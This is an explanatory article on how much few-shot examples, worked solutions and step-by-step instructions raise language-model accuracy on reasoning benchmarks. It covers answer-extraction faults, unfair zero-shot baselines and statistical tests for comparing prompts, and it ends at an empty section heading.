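# How much few-shot examples and added context improve the reasoning accuracy of language models

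## Kinds of prompt and the tests used to compare them

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a prompt is the text it receives before it answers. The wording of the prompt affects how often the answer is right. People often try to improve accuracy by adding material to the question, such as a few solved problems, the solution to a similar problem, a long record of working, or some notes. In the early 2020s, such additions could triple a model's score on school mathematics. With today's models, which are trained to reason, they usually raise the score only slightly and sometimes lower it.

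### What a model does with a prompt

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Everything the model has written so far is input for the next round, so it can use a subtotal in a later line only if it has written that subtotal down.

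Training changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on, whereas prompting leaves them unchanged. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Developers can then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further with data from one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. If a prompt contains eight solved problems, the model doesn't retain them after answering, so they have to be included again with the next question.

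Brown and colleagues called this use of the prompt in-context learning, and they left open whether the model learns a new task or only recognises one from its training. Later papers kept their terms. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved problems. A few-shot prompt puts some solved problems before the question, and "8-shot" means eight of them. Papers call these solved problems examples, exemplars or demonstrations.

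### One problem in four versions

Here is a small problem as a zero-shot prompt:

> One printer prints 12 pages a minute. A second printer is half as fast. How many minutes do the two need together to print 270 pages? Think step by step, then finish with "The answer is" and a number.

The second printer manages 6 pages a minute, the pair manage 18, and the answer is 15. In the other three versions this text stays the same, word for word, and one example goes in front of it. The random-example version uses any solved problem that comes to hand:

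> A garden is 9 metres long and 4 metres wide. How many metres of fence go around it? Two sides of 9 metres make 18 and two sides of 4 metres make 8. 18 + 8 = 26. The answer is 26.

For the similar-example version, a person or a search program looks through a store of solved problems for the one whose question most resembles the printer question, a method called similarity selection.

> Ana folds 10 leaflets a minute. Ben folds twice as many. How many minutes do the two need together to fold 240 leaflets? Ben folds 2 × 10 = 20 a minute. Together they fold 10 + 20 = 30 a minute. 240 ÷ 30 = 8. The answer is 8.

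Both problems are solved by adding the rates and then dividing, but Ben is twice as fast in the example, while the second printer is half as fast in the question. A model that copied the doubling would get 36 pages a minute and a wrong answer of 7.5.

The reasoning-trace version has the same leaflet question, but the solution is now the full record of someone working it out:

> Ana folds 10 a minute. Ben folds twice as many, so 20. Do I average the two rates? That gives 15 a minute and 16 minutes. But they fold at the same time, so the rates add up: 10 + 20 = 30. 240 ÷ 30 = 8. Check: in 8 minutes Ana folds 80 and Ben folds 160, and 80 + 160 = 240. Good. The answer is 8.

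Real traces are much longer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which DeepSeek-R1, working on a jigsaw problem, uses more than two hundred words to add 4 to 2 and divide 360 by 6, including a second look at the question.

All three examples show their steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the name chain of thought (CoT) to steps like these that a model writes before its answer. A prompt can get a model to write them by including examples with steps for the model to imitate, or by giving an instruction such as "Think step by step", which needs no example. The second method is called zero-shot CoT, and the printer prompt already uses it.

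### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The same four prompts affect different kinds of model differently. A base model has learned only to continue text. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model, the opening of a news story and hoped for an article, it often treated the opening as a tweet and continued with replies. Putting three earlier news articles in the prompt fixed this. Examples are the natural way to show a base model what sort of document to write.

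An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, so it normally answers a plain question. In preliminary runs, Cheng and colleagues found that base models gave repetitive output and ignored instructions, so they used only instruction-tuned models from then on. A reasoning model has had another stage of training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards attempts ending in a correct answer. It writes long working even when not asked to. Early reasoning models include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A reasoning model's response to the zero-shot printer prompt looks much like the trace above, including the checks and the false start. A reported gain from examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three kinds of model was tested.

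### The tests

Researchers compare prompts by running a model on a fixed set of questions with known answers and reporting its accuracy, the share it gets right. Differences are given in percentage points, so a rise from 70% to 73% is three points. The chance score is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Test | Content | Questions | Chance score | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
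| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | Near 0% | 0.08 points |
| MATH | Competition problems, easy to hard | 5,000 | Near 0% | 0.02 points |
| AIME | Hard competition problems | 30 a year | 0.1% | 3.3 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, four choices | 198 | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions, mixed format | 2,500 | Varies with the format | 0.04 points |

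GSM8K is the easiest of the five. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired people to write the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that spoil them, so a perfect solver should score above 98%.

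*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder test made up of problems from American school competitions in seven subjects, graded from level 1 to level 5. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who dislikes mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. MATH and GSM8K each come with about 7,500 separate training problems, from which experimenters usually take their few-shot examples.

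AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has two papers a year, each with 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Hendrycks and colleagues placed its problems at level 5. Its main advantage is that new papers every year give researchers questions that cannot have been in older models' training data. Its drawback is that one lucky answer moves the score by more than three percentage points, as the last column of the table shows.

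GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry rather than mathematics. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. The full set has 546 questions, the main set 448 and the Diamond set 198. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, a question got into Diamond only if two independent experts answered it correctly and people with doctorates in other sciences, who could use the internet freely, did not.

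The best models now answer nearly every question on the test correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on Diamond, against 69.7% for human experts, in the December 2025 results in UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a public program for running the test. By October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had reached 96.4% in a run by the research group Epoch AI, the top result in the website LLM Reference's table. That leaves only about seven questions to gain, so no prompt can raise the score much.

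A model that knows some chemistry can also score below the 25% expected from guessing, because Epoch AI gives credit on this test only for answers in the prescribed form, "Answer:" followed by a letter.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by subject experts from around the world. Guessing earns some points on the multiple-choice questions but almost none on the others. In the runs that Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Because the best model missed nearly half the questions, the test can still measure improvement from a better model or prompt.

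### How examples became standard practice

The practice of comparing prompts by their number of examples goes back to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On the analogy questions once used in American college admissions, it scored 53.7%, 59.1% and 65.2%. Guessing would score 20% on these questions, and the average applicant scored 57%.

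Examples helped GPT-3 most on unusual tasks that it would rarely have seen in training. Its accuracy at restoring a word with stray punctuation between its letters rose from 8% zero-shot to 67% few-shot. But its accuracy at reading a word spelled backwards stayed under 1%, however many examples it got. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy also tended to widen as models grew, which made few-shot prompting look promising.

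Ordinary examples did little for multi-step reasoning, so Wei and colleagues used eight word problems as examples and wrote out the steps of each solution by hand. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and from 15.6% to 46.9% for a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. Small models did not improve, and most of those with fewer than 10 billion weights got worse, writing fluent steps that made no sense.

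The 39-point gain for PaLM measures the effect of adding steps to the examples, since both prompts had eight examples, though people often quote it as the effect of the examples themselves. Two controls on LaMDA, another Google model, support this reading. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with plain examples and 14.3% when the examples included steps before the answer. The gain disappeared when rows of dots replaced the steps (6.4%) and when the steps came after the answer (6.1%).

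Wei and colleagues reported no zero-shot score, and Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, filled the gap. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then ran it a second time with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a final number they could mark. Finding the answer in a model's output in this way is called answer extraction. Their results on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned descendant of GPT-3, were these:

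| Prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without steps | 15.6% |
| Step-by-step instruction, no examples | 40.7% |
| Two examples with steps | 41.3% |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the instruction | 51.5% |

Adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K by 30 points. Two worked examples scored 0.6 points higher than the instruction, and eight scored 8 points higher, so most of the gain that people had credited to examples on this test was possible without them. The gap was larger on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, where eight worked examples reached 93.0% and the instruction reached 78.7%. On a test of common sense, the instruction lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

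Standard prompts still include examples. For instance, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests models on GPQA Diamond with one worked example in the prompt.

The models behind these results were much weaker than those a reader is likely to use now. GPT-3 added two four-digit numbers correctly about one time in four, even with examples. OpenAI's Codex, the best model that Wei and colleagues tried, scored 63.1% with eight worked examples on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on MATH in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Models this weak have a lot to gain from being shown how to set out their work, and later studies of stronger models have found much smaller gains.

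## Setting a fair zero-shot baseline

The benefit of examples is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, so it looks larger when the zero-shot score is too low. One common cause is that the scoring program misses correct answers because the zero-shot prompt didn't show the model how to format them. Another is that the prompt tells the model to answer immediately, without working through the problem. In both cases, examples may raise the score only by fixing a fault in the experiment, even though they appear to improve the model's reasoning.

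### The misread box

Cheng and colleagues found a scoring fault of this kind while comparing prompts on GSM8K and MATH. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion weights), Meta's LLaMA 3 models (1 to 70 billion), three models from Google and Mistral, and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B (7 billion each). Each model answered every question in both tests.

Every prompt, with or without examples, contained the same instruction: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." The `\boxed{}` command is a typesetting command that draws a box around the text between the braces. Since the zero-shot prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, only the examples differed between conditions.

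The GSM8K scoring scripts in OpenCompass, which Cheng and colleagues used, and in Open-Instruct, a similar evaluation package, usually ignore the box and take the last number in the response. Suppose a model answers the printer question from the previous section with "The printers need \boxed{15} minutes to print 270 pages." The script takes 270 and marks the answer wrong. In a real example from Cheng and colleagues' paper, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script extracted 12.

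Their examples hid the fault. Each one ended with a sentence such as "So the answer is 6" and nothing after it. Models that copied this ending finished on the right number, so the script read it correctly. The effect on Qwen2.5-72B's GSM8K score was as follows:

| Prompt and scoring | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| Zero-shot, last number in the response | 91.58% | 84.69% |
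| Zero-shot, number in the box | 95.83% | 90.27% |

With the original script, eight examples seem to add 4.2 points for the instruction-tuned model. With the corrected script, the zero-shot prompt scores 0.08 points higher, a difference of one question out of 1,319. For the base model, the apparent gain shrinks from 5.8 points to about a quarter of a point.

Cheng and colleagues corrected only the zero-shot scores in their chart of this effect, which slightly favours zero-shot. In later experiments they used the corrected script for every prompt, and few-shot accuracy was still no higher than zero-shot in most cases. However, LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B answered clearly more questions correctly with examples, even after the correction. The Qwen2.5-72B base model also rose from 70.6% to 75.8% on MATH, while its instruction-tuned version stayed level (81.6% zero-shot,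 81.3% with eight examples).

To find out which part of an example raised accuracy, Cheng and colleagues replaced the parts with "xxx" in stages, keeping the original last-number scoring. They first replaced the question in each example. They then replaced the question and the working, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is ...", and finally they replaced everything. Accuracy fell at each stage and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level once everything was replaced. The closing phrase alone kept part of the gain, though it contains no mathematics.

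In a second experiment, they damaged the examples more thoroughly by shuffling all the words or replacing half or all of them with "XXX". The accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models barely changed in most settings, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. It seems unlikely that the models were learning to reason from examples like these.

### One set of solutions, several scores

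A scoring rule can also make accuracy seem to climb as the number of examples grows. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took random examples from GSM8K's training problems, whose solutions end with four hash marks and the answer. They scored each model's solutions with a rule-based method, which searched for the last number after four hash marks, and a prompt-based method, which ran the model again and asked it to state its final answer as a single number. Both methods scored the same solutions, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the answer was extracted.

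These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten random draws of examples. The last column is the rule-based score divided by the share of answers the rule could parse.

| Examples | Rule-based accuracy | Prompt-based accuracy | Answers the rule could not read | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 96.5% | about 86% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% | 82.4% | about 84% |
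| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 39.9% | about 88% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% | 16.1% | about 87% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 4.6% | about 85% |

The model solved about 86% of the problems whether it saw one example or sixteen. Its rule-based score still rose by 78 points because the extra examples taught it to write hash marks. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rises from 10.6% to 78.8% under the rule, but only from 78.0% to 79.3% when it is asked for its answer.

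A sentence describing the answer format serves the same purpose as a long list of examples. With one example plus such an instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's rule-based score was 83.3%. The instruction seems to hurt performance slightly, since the prompt-based score with one example fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that following a required format distracts the model from the problem. They also point out that researchers often compare new methods with a few-shot baseline, and if few-shot prompting lowers the baseline score, every new method looks better than it is.

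No single rule for extracting answers is reliable in every setting. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with three rules. Taking the last number, the rule that failed for Cheng and colleagues, gave the highest score, 90.37%. Looking for a number after four hash marks gave 87.87%, and a looser search for an answer phrase or an equals sign gave 54.59%. XTuner, a library for training models, still includes the last-number and hash-mark rules as its "flexible" and "strict" options for GSM8K.

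### Examples do not guarantee a readable answer

The errors can also lower few-shot scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests gave each model five examples and then 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. A response counted only if it ended with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." All five examples used this format, but many models still wrote their answers another way.

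Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that staff rescored all 3,751 models with a better program. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually put answers in a box that the old script couldn't read. For example, the old script found no answer in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

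The ability to pick up a format from examples is reasonable to measure, but it should have its own score. Including it in a mathematics accuracy figure makes a model that can't follow a format look like one that can't do algebra. The old scoring combined the two on purpose. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user, ChuckMcSneed, asked why that model's MATH score was so low, and leaderboard staff replied that the test was meant to measure both abilities. They thought that models with too much instruction tuning were losing the ability to pick up a format.

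Extraction failures depend on the test as well as the model. For the open model Apertus-70B, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching rules failed to find an answer 0.1% of the time on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 21.2% of the time on GPQA. A script that works well in a trial on easy questions can therefore lose a fifth of the answers on a harder test.

Stronger models still lose points because of how their answers are formatted. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest based on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. When the organisers rescored frontier models after light repairs to the format of their answers, Claude Opus rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, and no model's score fell. Thirty-three teams tried chain of thought, and on average it lowered their scores. The organisers attributed this to the reasoning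 text, which made answers harder to extract and used up the time allowed.

Answers from reasoning models can be hard to extract because a model may name one option, reconsider and choose another, or reach its output limit while still reasoning. A script may also extract the wrong answer when a question asks for the *incorrect* statement. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) suggests that undocumented extraction methods may explain why researchers often can't reproduce published scores. It proposes having the model produce its answer again, much like the prompt-based method above. This gave higher scores than carefully tuned extraction rules and ranked the Qwen3 models roughly by size, as expected.

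### Prompts that forbid reasoning

A zero-shot prompt that demands just the answer makes an unfair baseline, even with perfect scoring, because it keeps the model from writing down the intermediate results it needs. Kojima and colleagues' one-sentence instruction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 30 points. An experimenter who compares examples containing steps with a zero-shot prompt that forbids steps will therefore credit the examples with a gain that the instruction alone could have produced.

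A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured this on GPQA Diamond. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models each question 25 times under each of three conditions:

- Direct: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- Step by step: "Think step by step."
- Default: the question with no added instruction, and no required format for the answer.

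Among the five non-reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 13.5 points over the direct prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds.

In the default condition, many of the models wrote some reasoning before answering, so the step-by-step instruction added little to what they already did. Much of the 13.5-point gain thus exists because the direct prompt lowers accuracy by forbidding reasoning, and a user who never forbids reasoning wouldn't see it. However, the default condition drops both the step-by-step instruction and the required answer format, so it does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

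Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts, which revealed changes that the averages hid. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o did not change significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points. Writing out the steps helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on questions that the model would otherwise have answered reliably.

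For the three reasoning models, the choice between direct and step-by-step prompts hardly mattered:

| Model | Change in average accuracy with "Think step by step" |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 points |
| o4-mini | +3.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 points |

The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly on all 25 attempts also fell by 13.1 percentage points. The step-by-step requests took 20% to 80% longer, adding roughly 10 to 20 seconds each. The changes were probably small because a reasoning model works through the problem before its visible answer begins, and asking it to answer directly does not switch that off. Forbidding reasoning therefore hurts an ordinary instruction-tuned model seriously and a reasoning model only mildly.

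Such baselines still appear in new work. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 elementary mathematics questions and told it to output only the letter of the correct option. It scored 54.5% zero-shot, 62.5% with 100 fixed examples and 66.0% with the five most similar examples from a pool of 300. The 11.5-point gain applies to a model that is not allowed to show its working, but the experiment had no condition in which the model could reason, so we can't infer how much the examples would add in normal use.

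The distortion from a direct-answer baseline depends on the task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) covers 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers, taken from 110 papers found in a search of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

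Sprague and colleagues then found the same split across 14 models and 20 sets of questions. Prompting for reasoning raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but barely helped on common-sense and reading questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. A direct-answer baseline therefore understates zero-shot accuracy far more on a mathematics test than on a reading test, where the effect is small. The study came out in 2024, before reasoning models were common, so its figures apply to models that depend on the prompt to start reasoning.

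A short limit on response length has the same effect as forbidding reasoning, and it is easier to overlook. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K questions, changing only this limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the responses. With its reasoning mode switched on and the same limit, the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning, gave no final answer, and scored 8.4%.

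*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that few-shot examples can limit how long a base model reasons on harder problems, so its evaluation uses zero-shot prompts there and samples many attempts. It adds that GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do much worse in this setting, which makes it less informative for them. For base models, it is worth running both few-shot and zero-shot prompts before choosing a baseline.

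### A checklist for the baseline

1. Accept several answer formats. The extraction program should look for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and use the last number only if nothing else turns up. It should compare values, so that 0.5 matches 1/2, and it should treat every prompt alike. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, the main pattern matched over 95% of most models' answers but only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of missing spaces. Report the share of unreadable answers for each prompt. If it differs much between prompts, the accuracy figures are not comparable.

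2. Read the rejected answers. A model that scores 96% on GSM8K gets about 55 questions wrong, few enough to check by hand. Cheng and colleagues found "100 cents" marked wrong where the key had 1 dollar, and "2:00" where it had 2. For a larger test, a sample will do. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a check of 100 extracted answers in which GPT-4o flagged five as doubtful, and a person then read those five and ten others. One was a clear error, where the model had changed its mind partway through and the extractor had missed the change. Another was ambiguous, so the extraction was 98–99% accurate.

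3. Use the model's default behaviour as the baseline. Give it the question and, at most, one line about where to put the answer. Do not tell it to be brief or to skip the explanation. For an older or smaller model, also run a version with "Think step by step", and compare the examples with whichever zero-shot prompt scores higher. Raise the length limit until almost no response reaches it.

4. Compare the baseline with published scores for the same model and test. Hugging Face discovered its fault because Qwen's scores were far below the ones its developers had reported. When a baseline for a DeepSeek model came out too low in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the researchers tried three prompt formats on 100 GSM8K questions and ruled out the format as the cause. They attributed the gap to their practice of always picking the most likely token, where the published runs had sampled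 with some randomness. A gap may also remain unexplained: Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce the 77.1% that the developers of Mathstral, a mathematics model, had reported with examples, and got at most 74.2%. Their zero-shot prompt scored 83.8%, so taking the published figure as the baseline would have set it almost seven points too low.

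## Telling a real difference from chance

Even with fair scoring, a few-shot prompt may score three points higher than a zero-shot one. The examples may have helped, or the test may happen to contain a few more questions that the few-shot prompt gets right. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how much scores vary by chance.

### The standard error of one score

Think of the test as a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, and suppose the model would get a share p of the whole pool right. Mark a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so that the average mark is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average, and a wrong one lies p below it. The average squared distance, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent marks add up, so the total of n marks has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that total divided by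 n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

> standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that scores 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033, or 3.3 points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 6.4 points.

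| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 70% | 8.4 points | ± 16.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 70% | 3.3 points | ± 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 50% | 1.0 point | ± 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95% | 0.6 points | ± 1.2 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 80% | 0.6 points | ± 1.1 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a gain of one to five points means one extra correct answer, while the confidence interval extends about five problems on either side of the score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

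The simple formula is less reliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing test results, uses the Wilson interval instead, which accounts for this. For a model that answers 191 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, the simple formula gives a range of 93.9% to 99.0%, while the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 98.3%.

### Comparing two prompts question by question

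Suppose one prompt scores 70% and another 75%, each on its own set of 198 questions. Both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the five-point gain runs from about −4 to +14 points.

Researchers usually test both prompts on the same questions, so they can use a better method called a paired comparison. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends taking the difference in scores on each question first, then calculating the standard error from those differences. A question that is hard under both prompts lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference between them.

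Cheng and colleagues counted how the errors overlapped when LLaMA3.1-8B answered GSM8K with no examples and with eight:

| | Eight-shot right | Eight-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 1,045 | 91 |
| Zero-shot wrong | 92 | 91 |

The eight-shot prompt got 1,137 questions right and the zero-shot prompt 1,136, both about 86%. But on 183 questions only one prompt was right, the eight-shot prompt on 92 and the zero-shot prompt on 91. Both were wrong on another 91 questions, compared with about 25 if their errors were unrelated, so some questions are hard for this model.

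The paired standard error comes from scoring each question +1 if only the eight-shot prompt got it right, −1 if only the zero-shot prompt did, and 0 otherwise. When the numbers of +1s and −1s are nearly equal, the standard error is the square root of their combined number divided by the total number of questions, which here is √183 / 1,319, or 1.03 points. Calculating it from the two averages alone would give 1.35 points. With the paired standard error, the 95% interval for the effect of the examples runs from −1.9 to +2.1 points. A five-point gain is therefore very unlikely, but the effect could still be a one-point gain or a one-point loss.

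The 183 changed outcomes, 14% of the test, are weak evidence that the examples did something important, because other edits change about as many answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence in each prompt changed 14.1%. The comparison with GSM8K is rough, since the model and test differ and Yang and colleagues counted every changed answer, including one wrong answer replaced by another. Still, it's a reason to add a reworded zero-shot prompt as a control. Cheng and colleagues reported no error bars because their models always picked the most likely token, so a rerun would give the same answers. Those answers could still change if the prompt were reworded.

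### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If two prompts are equally good, each of those questions is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Call the two counts b and c. The test statistic is

> ( |b − c| − 1 )² / ( b + c )

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. For equally good prompts, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, and researchers usually call a result beyond that line statistically significant. In the GSM8K case it is (1 − 1)² / 183 = 0. With 183 changed outcomes, the split would have to reach 106 to 77, a gain of 2.2 points, to cross the line.

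When fewer than 25 outcomes change, Chandrahas's library calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. Suppose a model answers 16 GPQA Diamond questions correctly only with examples and 8 only without them, a net gain of 8 questions, or four percentage points. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 about 15% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and at 0.15 most researchers would not accept the gain as real.

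### Asking each question many times

Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In an example from Miller, a test has 198 questions and should detect a real difference four times out of five. With one answer per question from each side of the comparison, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points, and with ten answers it is about 7.5. Even with unlimited answers, his formula gives 6.6 points, because the result still depends on which questions were chosen. If the answers had no randomness, detecting a three-point difference would take about 970 questions, and a one-point difference would take nine times as many.

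These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides' scores on individual questions. The correlation may well be higher for two prompts given to the same model, which would make smaller differences detectable. Even so, GPQA Diamond is poorly suited to detecting gains of one to five points.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that the uncertainty intervals published for several well-known tests are based only on reruns of the same questions, and he treats them as lower bounds on the real uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals separated none of them.

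Repeats can still show how dependable a model is. The Wharton group did this in March 2025 in its first report on prompting, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of four prompts. A question counted as passed under one of three standards: all 100 answers right, at least 90 right, or at least 51 right. The choice of standard decided whether a change to the prompt seemed to matter. This table shows how far the share of passed questions fell when they removed the line that told the model how to format its answer:

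| Right answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 8.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 90 of 100 | 5.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 51 of 100 | 1.5 points | −1.5 points |

Without the line, both models still got about the same questions right most of the time, but they made mistakes more often. The same pattern would appear if the marking program occasionally failed to read an answer.

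Meincke and colleagues also report that under the strictest standard, 100 correct answers in 100 attempts, GPT-4o's pass rate was only about five percentage points above random guessing, a difference that was not significant. They set the guessing rate at 25%, which is right for someone who picks one letter and gives it all 100 times. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never pass, so this comparison makes the models look worse than they were.

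The other two prompts began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". On one question GPT-4o was right 61 points more often with "Please", and on another it was right 63 points more often with "I order you". Luck would almost never produce gaps that large in 100 attempts. Across all 198 questions the gaps cancelled out, and the overall difference for GPT-4o was not significant under any standard. The only significant overall difference between these two prompts was for GPT-4o-mini, which passed 6.6 points more questions with "Please" under the 51% standard (p = 0.006). But the report's table includes 36 comparisons between prompts, and about two of them would have p-values below 0.05 by luck. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 36, the next with 0.05 divided by 35, and so on, stopping at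 the first failure. The 6.6-point difference is not significant after this correction.

### One experiment, four verdicts

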